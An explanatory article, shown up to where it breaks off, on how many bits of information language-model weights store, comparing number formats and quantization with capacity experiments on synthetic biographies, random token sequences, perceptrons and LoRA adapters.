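# How much information a neural network parameter holds: evidence from knowledge storage and quantization

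## What a weight stores and what is being counted

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called parameters or weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. A language model is trained on text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training changes only the weights, so anything the model retains from its training text is stored in them.

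Current language models have billions of weights, and software usually stores each one in 16 binary digits. Two lines of research suggest that this is more than the models need. In one, researchers train models on data whose information content they know exactly, then work out how much of it the weights hold, which is roughly two to four bits per weight. In the other, they round the weights of a finished model to much coarser numbers, and most models still work at 8 bits per weight, many at 4. "Bits" can refer to at least three different things here, so interpreting either result correctly requires knowing which one the researchers are counting.

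### Weights and number formats

A layer of a network turns one list of numbers into another. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs,

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n,$$

usually followed by some simple nonlinear function. Inputs of 2, −1 and 0.5 with weights of 0.0123, 0.3 and −0.2 give 0.0246 − 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.3754. A single weight therefore does one modest thing: it sets how strongly one input number counts towards one output number.

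Computers write such numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. A sign bit gives plus or minus, the exponent bits give a power of two, and the mantissa bits give the digits that the power of two multiplies. *ZipCCL* (2026), a paper on compressing the data that training machines exchange, lists BF16 as the most common format in language-model training. BF16 has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits, and the number they stand for is

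$$(-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 2^{\text{exponent}-127} \times 1.\text{mantissa}.$$

Take the weight 0.0123. The largest power of two below it is $2^{-7}$ = 0.0078125, so the exponent field holds −7 + 127 = 120, which is 01111000 in binary. Dividing 0.0123 by 0.0078125 leaves 1.5744. The leading 1 comes free, and the seven mantissa bits have to express 0.5744 in steps of 1/128. That is 73.52 steps, which rounds to 74, or 1001010. The computer stores

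`0 01111000 1001010`

and this stands for 0.0123291, not 0.0123. The next BF16 number down is 0.0122681, and there is nothing in between. With the other two weights left alone, the sum above changes from −0.3754 to about −0.3753.

The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. For example, *what is bfloat16 arithmetic* (2020) gives 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048 as three consecutive BF16 numbers, with gaps of 256 and 512 between them.

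FP32, the older 32-bit standard, also has 8 exponent bits, but it has 23 mantissa bits. BF16 is FP32 with the last 16 bits rounded away. Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues (2019) emulated it this way in *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training*, before the hardware was common. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier, to 57.2% accuracy with BF16 emulation, against 57.4% in FP32. They kept an FP32 copy of the weights for the training updates. Such a copy can help because BF16 numbers near the example value of 0.0123 lie about 0.00006 apart, so rounding would undo a training step of 0.00001.

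Integer formats have no exponent. Instead, a group of weights shares one scale factor, and each weight is stored as a whole number, from −128 to 127 in int8 (NVIDIA, *Introduction to Quantization*) or from −8 to 7 in int4 (NVIDIA, *Quantization Schemes*). Multiplying that number by the scale recovers the weight approximately. With an int4 scale of 0.01, the weight 0.0123 is stored as 1 and recovered as 0.01. With an int8 scale of 0.00055, which covers roughly the same range, it is stored as 22 and recovered as 0.0121. Replacing weights with a small set of allowed values in this way is called quantization.

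| Format | Layout | Distinct bit patterns | Gap between neighbours near 0.0123 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 sign, 8 exponent, 23 mantissa | about 4.3 billion | 0.0000000009 |
| FP16 | 1 sign, 5 exponent, 10 mantissa | 65,536 | 0.000008 |
| BF16 | 1 sign, 8 exponent, 7 mantissa | 65,536 | 0.00006 |
| int8 | whole number times a shared scale | 256 | 0.00055 (at the scale above) |
| int4 | whole number times a shared scale | 16 | 0.01 (at the scale above) |

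### Bits, entropy and code length

So far "bit" has meant a place in memory that holds a 0 or a 1, but a bit is also a unit of information. Learning which of $T$ equally likely options is true gives $\log_2 T$ bits, so a fair coin flip gives one bit and a birthday, one day out of 365, gives about 8.5. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented people whose birth dates they drew from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years, which makes 67,200 possible dates, or 16.04 bits each. A BF16 weight has 65,536 possible patterns, slightly too few to encode any one of these dates even if every pattern were available for dates.

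When the options are not equally likely, the average information per outcome is the entropy,

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits per toss. A good code can record a thousand tosses in about 470 binary digits on average, because it uses fewer digits for likely sequences than for rare ones.

The best code spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on an outcome of probability $p$. This is where language models come in. At each position in a text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss there is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. If three successive tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the passage costs 6 bits in all. (Training software usually works in natural logarithms; dividing by 0.693 converts its losses to bits.)

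The 6 bits are close to the length of a file one could actually write using arithmetic coding. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the string "AIXI". The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so the encoder keeps the part from 0 to 0.45. After A, the model gives I a probability of 0.6, and the encoder keeps I's share of the remaining interval, from 0.09 to 0.36. The next two letters narrow the interval further, until the seven binary digits 0101010 are enough to identify it. The width of the final interval is the product of all the probabilities, and identifying an interval of width $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ binary digits. A decoder with the same model retraces the steps and recovers the text exactly. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026)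 puts the overhead at no more than 2 bits for the whole text, however long it is.

This can be used to measure how much information training put into a model. Before training, encoding one of the invented birth dates takes 16.04 bits. If the trained model gives the right date a probability of one half, encoding it takes 1 bit, and the other 15.04 bits are stored in the weights. Adding up these reductions over a whole dataset gives a total for the model.

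However, the decoder needs the weights as well as the code, a point that *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) also makes. Delétang and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B, which has seven billion weights, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size. Including the weights, at two bytes each, brought the total to 1,409% of the original size.

### Three quantities with the same unit

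The **bit width** is the number of bits a format uses to store each weight. BF16 uses 16 bits, regardless of the weight's value or the model's training data.

The **entropy of the weights as numbers** is how unpredictable the stored values are. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, counted how often each sign, exponent and mantissa occurs in the linear-layer weights of several recent language models. Signs and mantissas were spread almost evenly, so they use nearly all of their 8 bits. Only about 40 of the 256 possible exponent values appeared, and the entropy of the exponent was about 2.6 bits out of 8. The total is about 11 bits per weight. Zhang and colleagues then built a format that achieves this in practice, shrinking Llama 3.1 8B from 16.06 to 11.24 gigabytes while preserving every weight exactly.

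Entropy measures how many bits it takes to write the weights down, whatever those bits represent. A weight with 11 bits of entropy may therefore hold fewer than 11 bits of knowledge. Before training, for example, a network's weights are random numbers. They are hard to compress, so their entropy is high, but they hold no information about the training text because the network has not processed any.

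The **information the weights hold about the training data** is the quantity that the capacity experiments are after. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, define it as a fall in uncertainty. Write $X$ for the data and $\hat\Theta$ for the trained weights. Then

$$I(X,\hat\Theta) = H(X) - H(X \mid \hat\Theta),$$

the entropy of the data minus whatever uncertainty about the data remains once the weights are known. The birth date that fell from 16 bits to 1 is a small instance of it. Divided by the number of weights, this quantity came out at about 2 bits per parameter for Allen-Zhu and Li and about 3.6 for Morris and colleagues, who used different data.

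### Why the bit width sets a ceiling

No training method, however clever, can push the information about the data above the number of stored bits, and a counting argument is enough to show it. Suppose a network has $P$ weights of $b$ bits each. The memory that holds them consists of $bP$ binary digits, so it has $2^{bP}$ possible states. Suppose the data are $N$ facts, each drawn independently from $T$ equally likely options. Then there are $T^N$ possible datasets. If the trained network is to reproduce any of them without error, two different datasets must always lead to different weights, because the same weights give the same answers. So there have to be at least as many states as datasets:

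$$2^{bP} \ge T^N, \quad\text{or}\quad bP \ge N\log_2 T.$$

A network of 1,000 int8 weights has 8,000 stored bits. Given a fixed list of names, it can hold the birth dates of at most 498 people, or 997 if the weights are in BF16. A weight stored in $b$ bits can hold at most $b$ bits of information, so the limit is 8 bits for an int8 weight and 4 for an int4 weight.

The argument depends on the data being random. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that the limit doesn't apply to a single fixed dataset, since a programmer could write the whole list of birthdays into the structure of the network and need no weights. This is one reason capacity experiments use randomly generated data.

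Real models also make mistakes, and the bound survives that. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version for their synthetic data in which the model gets credit only for the uncertainty it removes. A more general form follows from the definition above, because mutual information is symmetric:

$$I(X,\hat\Theta) = H(\hat\Theta) - H(\hat\Theta \mid X) \le H(\hat\Theta) \le bP.$$

Morris and colleagues state the corresponding limit for their measure of memorization. The information about the data cannot exceed the entropy of the trained weights, which cannot exceed the storage. In BF16 models, each weight holds roughly 2 to 4 bits of information about the data, has about 11 bits of entropy and takes up 16 bits of storage. The entropy in the limit is that of the full set of weights across all the training runs that might have happened, but Zhang and colleagues estimated the 11 bits by pooling the individual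 weights of finished models. Their estimate ignores any regularities between weights, so it is probably high.

### An average, and the question of the low-order digits

A model's bits per parameter is an average, the total number of bits it stores divided by its number of parameters. In Allen-Zhu and Li's example, a model with 100 million parameters that stores 220 million bits of knowledge has a ratio of 2.2. Individual weights could hold different amounts. The ratio would be the same if half the weights held nothing and the other half held 4.4 bits each.

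The average number of bits per weight is also not a measure of what each weight holds, because information can belong to a group of weights without belonging to any one of them. For example, the last mantissa bits of eight weights could look random, except that the number of 1s among them is even if some fact is true and odd if it is false. Together the weights hold one bit about the fact, an average of one eighth of a bit each, but inspecting any seven of them reveals nothing about it.

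The average amount of information a weight holds doesn't show which of its digits hold it. If a 16-bit weight holds only two to four bits about the training data on average, the first few digits may carry the knowledge, and the low-order digits, which rounding removes, may be noise. But in the same imaginary case, the model also holds very little per weight, and all of it is in the last digit, where the slightest rounding would destroy it.

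Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so contrived. A weight acts through a weighted sum, and changing the last digit of one weight barely changes that sum. But a layer sums thousands of weighted inputs, so many tiny changes could in principle matter together. Measuring capacity shows how much information the weights hold, but not which digits carry it. Finding that out requires altering the low-order digits of a trained model's weights and measuring what the model loses.

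## Measuring stored facts with synthetic biographies

Measuring how much information a model loses when its weights change requires knowing how much it held before. Nobody knows this for models trained on ordinary text, because a text such as an encyclopedia article mixes facts with phrasing, repeats material from other articles, and contains much that a reader could guess. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem by inventing people with random attributes. They trained language models only on biographies of these people and calculated how many bits of information about those attributes the weights stored.

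### Inventing the people

In this method, a fact is a name, an attribute and a value, such as (Anya Forger, birthday, 10/2/1996). To build the main dataset, called bioS, a program draws $N$ different names at random from 160 million possible ones. It then picks a value for each person's attributes independently and uniformly at random.

| Attribute | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
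| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| All six together | about 212 trillion | 47.59 |

The biographies also mention the city where the person works. That is always the city of the employer's headquarters, so it adds no information.

The program then writes each person's attributes as six English sentences. It has 50 templates for each sentence, picks one at random and shuffles the order of the sentences, which allows about 11 trillion different biographies of the same person. A model can therefore be trained on a person's birthday a thousand times without the same paragraph repeating. Each time a fact appears in training counts as one exposure. A single pass over the training data can include many exposures to the same fact, since a large web crawl might give the capital of the United States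 a million times.

The models start from random weights and learn by ordinary next-token prediction, so whatever they know about these people comes from the biographies.

Random attributes ensure that the network doesn't have the answers built in, and they also make the information easy to count. If graduates of one university tended to work for one employer, a model could learn that tendency and get many employers right while storing little information, and nobody could say exactly how much information the data contained. Choosing each attribute independently and uniformly prevents this, so the total can be calculated from the lengths of the lists of possible values.

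### From loss to bits

After training, Allen-Zhu and Li run the model over the biographies and record its loss only on the tokens that spell out the name and the values. They leave out phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" because these come from a template, so predicting them well is not evidence that the model has stored facts about the person. They add the losses up rather than average them, so the result covers the whole name or value, however many tokens the tokenizer splits it into.

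This yields two numbers. The first, $p_1$, is the summed loss on a person's name, averaged over all $N$ people. The second, $p_2$, is the same for the person's attribute values. Both are in natural logarithms. For a model with $P$ parameters, the bits per parameter are then

$$R = \frac{N\log_2\dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + N\log_2\dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P},$$

where $N_0$ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and $S_0$ is the number of possible attribute combinations, 212 trillion.

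The attribute term is easier to interpret. If a model has learned the lists of options but nothing about the person, its best prediction spreads probability evenly over all the combinations. Its loss is then $\ln S_0$, so the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is zero. Perfect recall gives $p_2 = 0$ and the full 47.6 bits. Between these extremes, $e^{p_2}$ behaves like the number of equally likely combinations remaining, so if a model has stored the year of birth but not the day, the term still counts the year.

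Names count because the model has to learn which of 160 million possible people exist. Even a perfect model has some loss on names, because any of the $N$ people might come next at the start of a biography. The best it can do is give each of them a probability of $1/N$, so $p_1 = \ln N$ and the model is credited with $\log_2(N_0/N)$ bits per name. Leaving names out would miss 13% of the information in a set of a million people and 23% in a set of ten thousand.

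The formula's estimate is slightly low. An exact count of the ways to choose a million names from 160 million, ignoring order, gives about 8.8 bits per name, while the formula gives 7.3. The formula also leaves out the information in the lists of cities, universities and employers, although for large $N$ this is very small compared with the information about the people.

### A million people

For $N$ = 1,000,000 people, each person's attributes contain 47.6 bits and each name adds $\log_2(160)$ = 7.3 bits. The total is 54.9 bits per person, or about 55 million bits for the set. At 2 bits per parameter, a model needs about 27 million parameters to store the set.

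Now suppose someone trains a smaller model, with 20 million parameters, on the same people. It learns the names perfectly but many of the values only partly, with a summed loss of 10 per person. Dividing by 0.693 converts this to 14.4 bits of remaining uncertainty. The model has stored 47.6 − 14.4 + 7.3 = 40.5 bits per person, which is 40.5 million bits, or 2.02 per parameter, so it is at capacity even though it gets many answers wrong.

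A model with 100 million parameters could learn everything about these people and still score only 0.55, because the data contain no more information. A low ratio can therefore result from too few facts or too little capacity. To tell which, one can train models of many sizes on datasets of many sizes and look for the highest ratio any of them reaches.

### The two-bit result

Allen-Zhu and Li did this with models of 1 million to 500 million parameters and datasets of 10,000 to 10 million people, using 1,000 exposures per person and 16-bit mixed precision. The models were versions of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 with a newer way of encoding word positions. The best ratio was consistently at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. Deep, narrow networks and shallow, wide ones stored about the same amount per parameter, although single-layer networks stored slightly less. Rounding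 the trained models' parameters to 8 bits did not change the ratio.

Models recalled nearly all the facts when the dataset held no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, which left a little capacity unused. Storing the million people reliably would therefore take about 30 million parameters rather than 27 million.

The evidence is thinner for the largest models. For datasets of 2 million people or more, the researchers trained only one size of model per dataset at 1,000 exposures (the run on 10 million people took 64 A100 processors eight and a half days). They chose each size so that the dataset contained about 2 bits of information per parameter, which meant the model couldn't score much above 2 whatever its capacity. These runs show that large models reach 2 bits per parameter, but the evidence for the 2.3 ceiling comes from smaller models.

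The ratio changed little with different data. It stayed near 2, though slightly lower, when the model read one fixed biography of each person a thousand times, and also when another language model, Llama 2, wrote 40 biographies of each person in freer prose. A more abstract dataset replaced cities and employers with numbered IDs made of random strings. The researchers varied the number of IDs per person from 1 to 50 and the number of options for each piece of an ID from 10 to 10,000, and the peak ratio was again at least 2.

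Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. They trained GPT-2-style models of 1 to 40 million parameters on biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 invented people. Half of the models ran the text through the same layers four times, but this did not increase how much each parameter stored.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, replaced English text with three-token facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and a randomly chosen object. The model has to supply the object. They tuned the training settings extensively, allowed up to 40,000 exposures, and searched for the smallest one-layer model that got every fact right. For datasets of 1,560 to 49,920 facts, that model held between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter. Smaller datasets gave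 lower ratios, from 0.72 to 1.80. Since these models had up to forty times as many exposures as those of Allen-Zhu and Li, it seems unlikely that the 2-bit figure is the result of stopping training too soon.

Basareh and colleagues emphasise that the number of facts a model can hold grows exponentially with its width (the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent a token), which at first seems to contradict the two-bit rule. They argue that the parameters needed per fact keep falling as the dataset grows, and that earlier studies found a linear relationship because their models were trained too briefly and tuned too little. But this claim leaves out the embedding table, which stores one such list for every token in the vocabulary. Each entity in their data has its own token, so the table grows with the number of facts. At 49,920 facts, the table has about 316,000 parameters and the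 rest of the network has 4,617. The facts amount to roughly 700,000 bits. Storing them all outside the table would take more than 150 bits per parameter, far more than even a 32-bit weight can hold, so most of the information must be in the table.

The same researchers kept the number of facts at 9,216 but shrank the vocabulary, going from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations. The necessary width rose from 6 to 45 because the embedding table was smaller and the other weights had to store more of the facts. Their figures work out to about 2.2 bits per parameter in the first case and 1.8 in the second, counting all parameters, so the capacity per parameter changed far less than where the facts were stored.

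The measured bits per parameter for the biographies also depend on which parameters are counted. The biographies use only 3,275 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, and Allen-Zhu and Li leave the unused rows of the embedding table out of $P$. This reduces the count for the small version of GPT-2 from the usual 124 million parameters to 88 million. Including the unused rows would lower 2 bits per parameter to 1.4 for this model.

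### Rare facts, architecture and junk

A model is unlikely to see a fact 1,000 times in training if only a few web pages mention it. When Allen-Zhu and Li cut the number of exposures from 1,000 to 100, the peak fell from 2 bits per parameter to about 1, so the 2-bit figure applies to facts that come up often.

This bears on their best-known extrapolation, that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits and therefore all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. They estimate that the two sources contain 20.5 billion words and believe the sources hold fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or under 0.7 bits per word, but nobody measured that. The model would also need to see each fact about a thousand times. Basareh and colleagues cite a very different estimate by Lu and colleagues, that memorising Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take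 around a trillion parameters. Lu and colleagues based this on 50 to 200 passes over their data, though their models kept improving up to about 1,000 passes.

Researchers can also use the ratio in reverse, to estimate a model's size from how much it knows. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a paper on estimating undisclosed parameter counts this way, takes 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the plausible range. The upper part of that range comes from the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues found with random sequences. The method can underestimate a model's size when applied to rare facts. If the model stores them at 1 bit per parameter, dividing the total number of bits by 2 gives half the true parameter count.

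At 1,000 exposures, the design of the network barely affects the ratio. Allen-Zhu and Li found about the same ratio for Llama and Mistral, two later families of models, as for GPT-2, except in very small networks. These models are all transformers, which alternate between attention layers that move information between positions in the text and MLP layers that process each position separately. Removing the MLP layers from GPT-2 left the ratio unchanged, so attention layers can store facts too, although many people think models store them in the MLP layers.

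Differences appeared at 100 exposures, where Llama's ratio was up to 1.3 times lower than GPT-2's. The researchers traced this to Llama's gated MLP, a variant that multiplies two sets of outputs together and is harder to train. Removing the MLP layers lowered the ratio by a factor of more than 1.5. These gaps close with longer training, so they reflect how fast a network learns rather than how much it can hold. In a 2025 follow-up on network design, Allen-Zhu deliberately stopped training at 100 exposures so that such differences would show. Adding small layers that mix neighbouring tokens raised Llama's score by 10 to 15%.

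The storage capacity of a mixture-of-experts model depends much more on its total number of parameters than on the number it uses at one time. Each layer of these models has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only one or two of them. Allen-Zhu and Li's models with 32 experts used 8.8% of their parameters on each token. Yet their capacity per parameter, counting all the experts, was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model at 1,000 exposures, and 1.5 times lower at 100.

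Useless training text did far more damage. In one experiment, seven eighths of the tokens were junk describing people from a pool of 100 million, so many that the model learned almost nothing about any of them. The other eighth described the people of interest, with 100 exposures to each. The model stored about 20 times less about them than it did with the same 100 exposures and no junk. The shortfall from that 100-exposure baseline fell to a factor of 3 at 300 exposures, 1.5 at 600 and 1.3 at 1,000. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm.

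Putting a special token in front of every useful biography, like adding "wikipedia.org" before each Wikipedia paragraph, reduced the loss in stored facts at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The training included no explanation of the token. Since the network's size and the useful facts hadn't changed, the junk must have interfered mainly with learning. A low ratio in a model trained on mixed web text may have the same cause.

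### Getting the facts out again

A low loss on the biographies might only mean that a model can continue familiar sentences. To test whether their models could also answer questions about the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birthday of Anya Briar Forger?", along with the answers. They then asked the same kinds of question about the other half. The fine-tuning data contained no facts about these people, so a correct answer had to come from what the model had stored earlier.

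The models passed the test for most of the knowledge they had stored. Accuracy fell noticeably only in models at the limit of their capacity, by a factor of 1.2 compared with completing the original biographies.

Varied wording in the training data affects whether a model can use the facts it stores. Models trained on one fixed biography per person also stored nearly 2 bits per parameter, but earlier work by the same researchers had found that almost none of the knowledge in such data could be extracted through questions. A model can evidently store a fact, in the sense that the fact lowers its loss, and still be unable to use it outside the original sentence.

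To test where knowledge is stored, Allen-Zhu and Li also removed the last layer from models close to their capacity and probed what remained. If each of $L$ layers held an equal and separate share of the knowledge, a fraction $1 - 1/L$ would survive, or eleven twelfths in a twelve-layer model. They report that the surviving fraction can be significantly smaller, and compare the model to a safe with combination locks. They left the experiment out of the paper because they did not find it particularly interesting, so there are no figures for judging the result.

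Even if the remark is accurate, it has two possible explanations. The information about a fact may be spread over several layers, so that each holds a part that is useless alone. Or the fact may be stored mostly in the earlier layers, and the last layer may perform a final step that many facts need to be read out. In both cases, removing a layer destroys more than its share of the stored knowledge, but neither explanation implies anything about how precisely any single weight has to be set.

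### What the count leaves out

The formula counts only the information in names and attribute values, although the models also had to learn the structure of English sentences. When every person had one fixed biography, the ratio was slightly lower, which Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to capacity wasted on memorising sentence structures. The figure of two bits per parameter therefore covers only the counted facts, and the total information stored must be somewhat higher.

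The biography test also doesn't measure skills. Zhu and colleagues had networks evaluate arithmetic expressions without writing out intermediate steps. A two-layer network got 21.5% of the shorter expressions right, and 98.1% when they ran the text through the same two layers six times. Looping hadn't increased the bits per parameter in the biography test, so two networks can have the same capacity for facts and differ greatly in what they can do.

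The biographies also contain no facts that follow from others, as *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) notes. In real data, one fact often implies another. If Anna is Ben's sister, then Ben is Anna's sibling, and a model that has learned this rule needs to store the connection only once. Basareh and colleagues tested this with relations that always hold in both directions, and with relations that follow from two others, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". With 360 or more facts, both kinds of data fitted into smaller networks than the same number of random facts. The saving required careful training and disappeared when the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size.

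## Measuring memorised random sequences, and why the estimates differ

Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies stated facts in English sentences. Morris and colleagues instead trained models on random tokens, which contain nothing to learn except the sequences themselves, and found about 3.6 bits per parameter, compared with Allen-Zhu and Li's 2. Related experiments have given figures from under 1 bit to about 5. Differences in training and in how bits are counted explain much of that range, but the gap between 2 and 3.6 is harder to explain.

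### Random tokens

In the main experiment, a program draws every token independently and with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits, so a sequence of 64 tokens carries 704. Knowing some of the sequences is no help in predicting the others. For a sequence it has never seen, a model can do no better on average than give every token a probability of 1/2,048, which makes the code length 704 bits. If a trained model encodes its training sequences in fewer bits than that, the saving must come from information in its weights. For $N$ sequences $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the stored information is

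$$704N - \sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(-\log_2 p(x_i)\bigr),$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to the whole sequence. A model that gives each token of a sequence a probability of one half needs 64 bits for it and has stored the other 640.

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the method and checked that it measures only storage. They scored their trained models on 1,024 random sequences that had not appeared in training, and the models saved less than 0.25 bits per sequence.

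To find a model's capacity, Morris and colleagues trained it from scratch on larger and larger datasets. Small datasets fit completely, so the stored total equalled the entropy of the data. Beyond some size the total stopped growing, and they took the highest total as the capacity. Their models followed the GPT-2 design, with 1 to 8 layers and roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Each run lasted a million steps with 2,048 sequences per step, and they repeated each run with five random seeds.

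Their model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most 25.1 million bits, or about 3.65 per parameter, equivalent to about 35,650 complete sequences. A dataset of 20,000 sequences (14.1 million bits) would fit. A dataset of 100,000 sequences would contain 70.4 million bits, and the model could hold only 36% of them, so its average loss could fall from 11 bits per token to no lower than about 7. The weights take up 110 million bits in BF16.

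(Two other figures in the paper for this capacity appear to have the wrong units. A caption gives it as 23.9 MB, which would be 28 bits per parameter, more than a BF16 weight can hold. A passage on training curves gives about 3.6 million bits, which would be about half a bit per parameter. The first was probably meant as millions of bits and the second as bits per parameter.)

The total falls below the plateau when the dataset is very large. With 4 million sequences, the same model ended training with about 80% of its usual total, and with 8 million it had about 55%. Training ran for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, or about 2 billion presentations. The model therefore saw each sequence 57,000 times when the dataset was just large enough to fill it, but only 256 times when the dataset had 8 million sequences. Morris and colleagues expect that these lower totals would have kept rising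 with more training.

They also tested whether the result depends on sequence length or vocabulary size. If a model's capacity is 3.64 bits per parameter, the total it stores should equal the dataset's entropy or the model's capacity, whichever is smaller. When they kept the number of sequences at 4,096 and varied the length from 4 to 256 tokens, the predicted totals were off by an average of 1.7%. When they varied the vocabulary from 128 to 4,096 tokens, the average error was 1.8%.

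In the vocabulary test, the embedding table also seemed to add capacity at about the same rate as the rest of the network. A larger vocabulary needs a larger embedding table, so the model grew from 421,000 parameters with a vocabulary of 128 tokens to 667,000 with 2,048. The total information it stored rose from 1.49 to 2.39 million bits, or about 3.7 bits for each added parameter.

### Sixteen more bits per weight

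Morris and colleagues ran most of their experiments in BF16. To test whether more precise weights hold more information, they repeated the measurement in FP32 for 16 model shapes. Mean capacity rose from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, and every shape had a higher capacity in FP32, by 0.04 to 0.64 bits per parameter. The 3.51 figure is the plain average over these 16 shapes, while the commonly quoted 3.6 comes from fitting a line to capacity against model size.

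FP32 has 16 more mantissa bits than BF16, which makes its steps 65,536 times finer, but models trained in FP32 stored only 0.32 more bits per parameter on average. The models used 22% of the space their weights occupy in BF16 and 12% in FP32.

This is good evidence that ordinary training stores very little information in the digits that FP32 has and BF16 lacks. It doesn't show how the 3.5 bits are distributed among BF16's 16 bits, because Morris and colleagues tested nothing below 16 bits. Nor does it imply that halving the precision again, to 8 bits, would also reduce capacity by about a third of a bit.

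Even the 0.32 bits may come from the effect of precision on learning, rather than from information stored in the extra digits. If the weights were in BF16 during training, as the description of the experiment implies, rounding would have cancelled many small updates, like the step of 0.00001 to a weight of 0.0123 in the earlier example. An FP32 model can accumulate such steps until they change a leading digit. It could therefore reach a better set of weights and store more, even if a BF16 copy of the finished weights worked just as well. Rounding the trained FP32 models to BF16 and measuring them again would distinguish between the two explanations.

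### What precision can buy in principle

For the simplest network, mathematicians and physicists have worked out the capacity exactly, without training anything. A perceptron has a single layer, which answers yes or no according to the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose it has $n$ weights and has to give randomly chosen answers to $N$ random input patterns. Each answer is one bit. Thomas Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, counted how many of the $2^N$ possible sets of answers some choice of weights can produce:

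$$C(N,n) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

With 2 weights, this gives all 4 possible answer sets for 2 patterns, 8 out of 16 for 4 patterns, and 12 out of 64 for 6 patterns. The fraction of answer sets a perceptron can produce is exactly one half when there are twice as many patterns as weights, and in larger networks it falls abruptly around that point. A perceptron with 100 weights can produce more than 99.9% of the possible answer sets for 150 patterns, half of them for 200, and fewer than one in ten million for 300. Its capacity is therefore 2 bits per weight. Elizabeth Gardner (1988) reached the same limit using methods from statistical physics in *The Space of Interactions in Neural Network Models*.

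These weights are real numbers with unlimited digits, yet they hold only 2 bits each. Weights restricted to +1 or −1 can hold at most 1 bit each by the counting argument, and Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage Capacity of Memory Networks with Binary Couplings*, calculated a capacity of about 0.83 bits. So in a perceptron, the first binary digit of each weight contributes about 0.83 bits, and all the later digits together add less than 1.2.

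Deeper networks don't have this limit. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, proved that a transformer can memorise $N$ labels with about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters, provided the tokens in its inputs are not too similar to one another. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a million labels would need about a thousand parameters. The counting argument still holds, because each parameter needs about a thousand bits, or about a million bits in all. The network in the proof is very deep but only 14 numbers wide, and its weights are constructed mathematically rather than trained.

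Low-order digits can therefore hold a lot of information in a transformer. Morris and colleagues found almost none in the last 16 digits of FP32, probably because gradient descent doesn't find solutions like the one in the proof. Their result describes trained weights and doesn't limit how much a weight of a given precision could hold.

### Low readings

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, applied the random-data method to very small transformers, with about 5,500 to 20,700 parameters, and found only 0.785 bits per parameter. They were studying grokking, in which a model gets its training examples right long before it can handle new ones, and they needed to know how much their models could memorise. Each example had four random tokens and a random label chosen from 115, so each label contains 6.85 bits.

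Several of their settings work against memorisation. Weight decay shrank every weight by a thousandth at each training step. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's internal values during training, affected 20% of the values in the MLP layers. Training stopped after at most 5,000 passes through the data, and earlier if the loss stopped improving. Their score also has no floor, so a confident wrong answer can cancel what the model has stored about several other examples. Song and Ye didn't vary these settings separately in the capacity measurement, so the contribution of each is unknown. They present the result as what their models achieved, not as an upper bound for the architecture. (Forcing their fitted line through zero gives 0.83, but the match with Krauth and Mézard's figure is a coincidence. Song and Ye's weights were in FP32.)

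Tan and colleagues changed one thing at a time, so their experiments are more informative about causes. They mainly study LoRA, which adapts a finished model without changing its weights. For a weight matrix $W$, LoRA trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ and uses $W + \frac{a}{r}BA$ in place of $W$, where $a$ is a fixed scale and the rank $r$ is the number of columns of $B$. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million weights, but a rank-1 adapter for it has only 2,000. They trained such adapters on random sequences of 64 tokens, again worth 704 bits each, and divided the stored bits by the number of adapter parameters.

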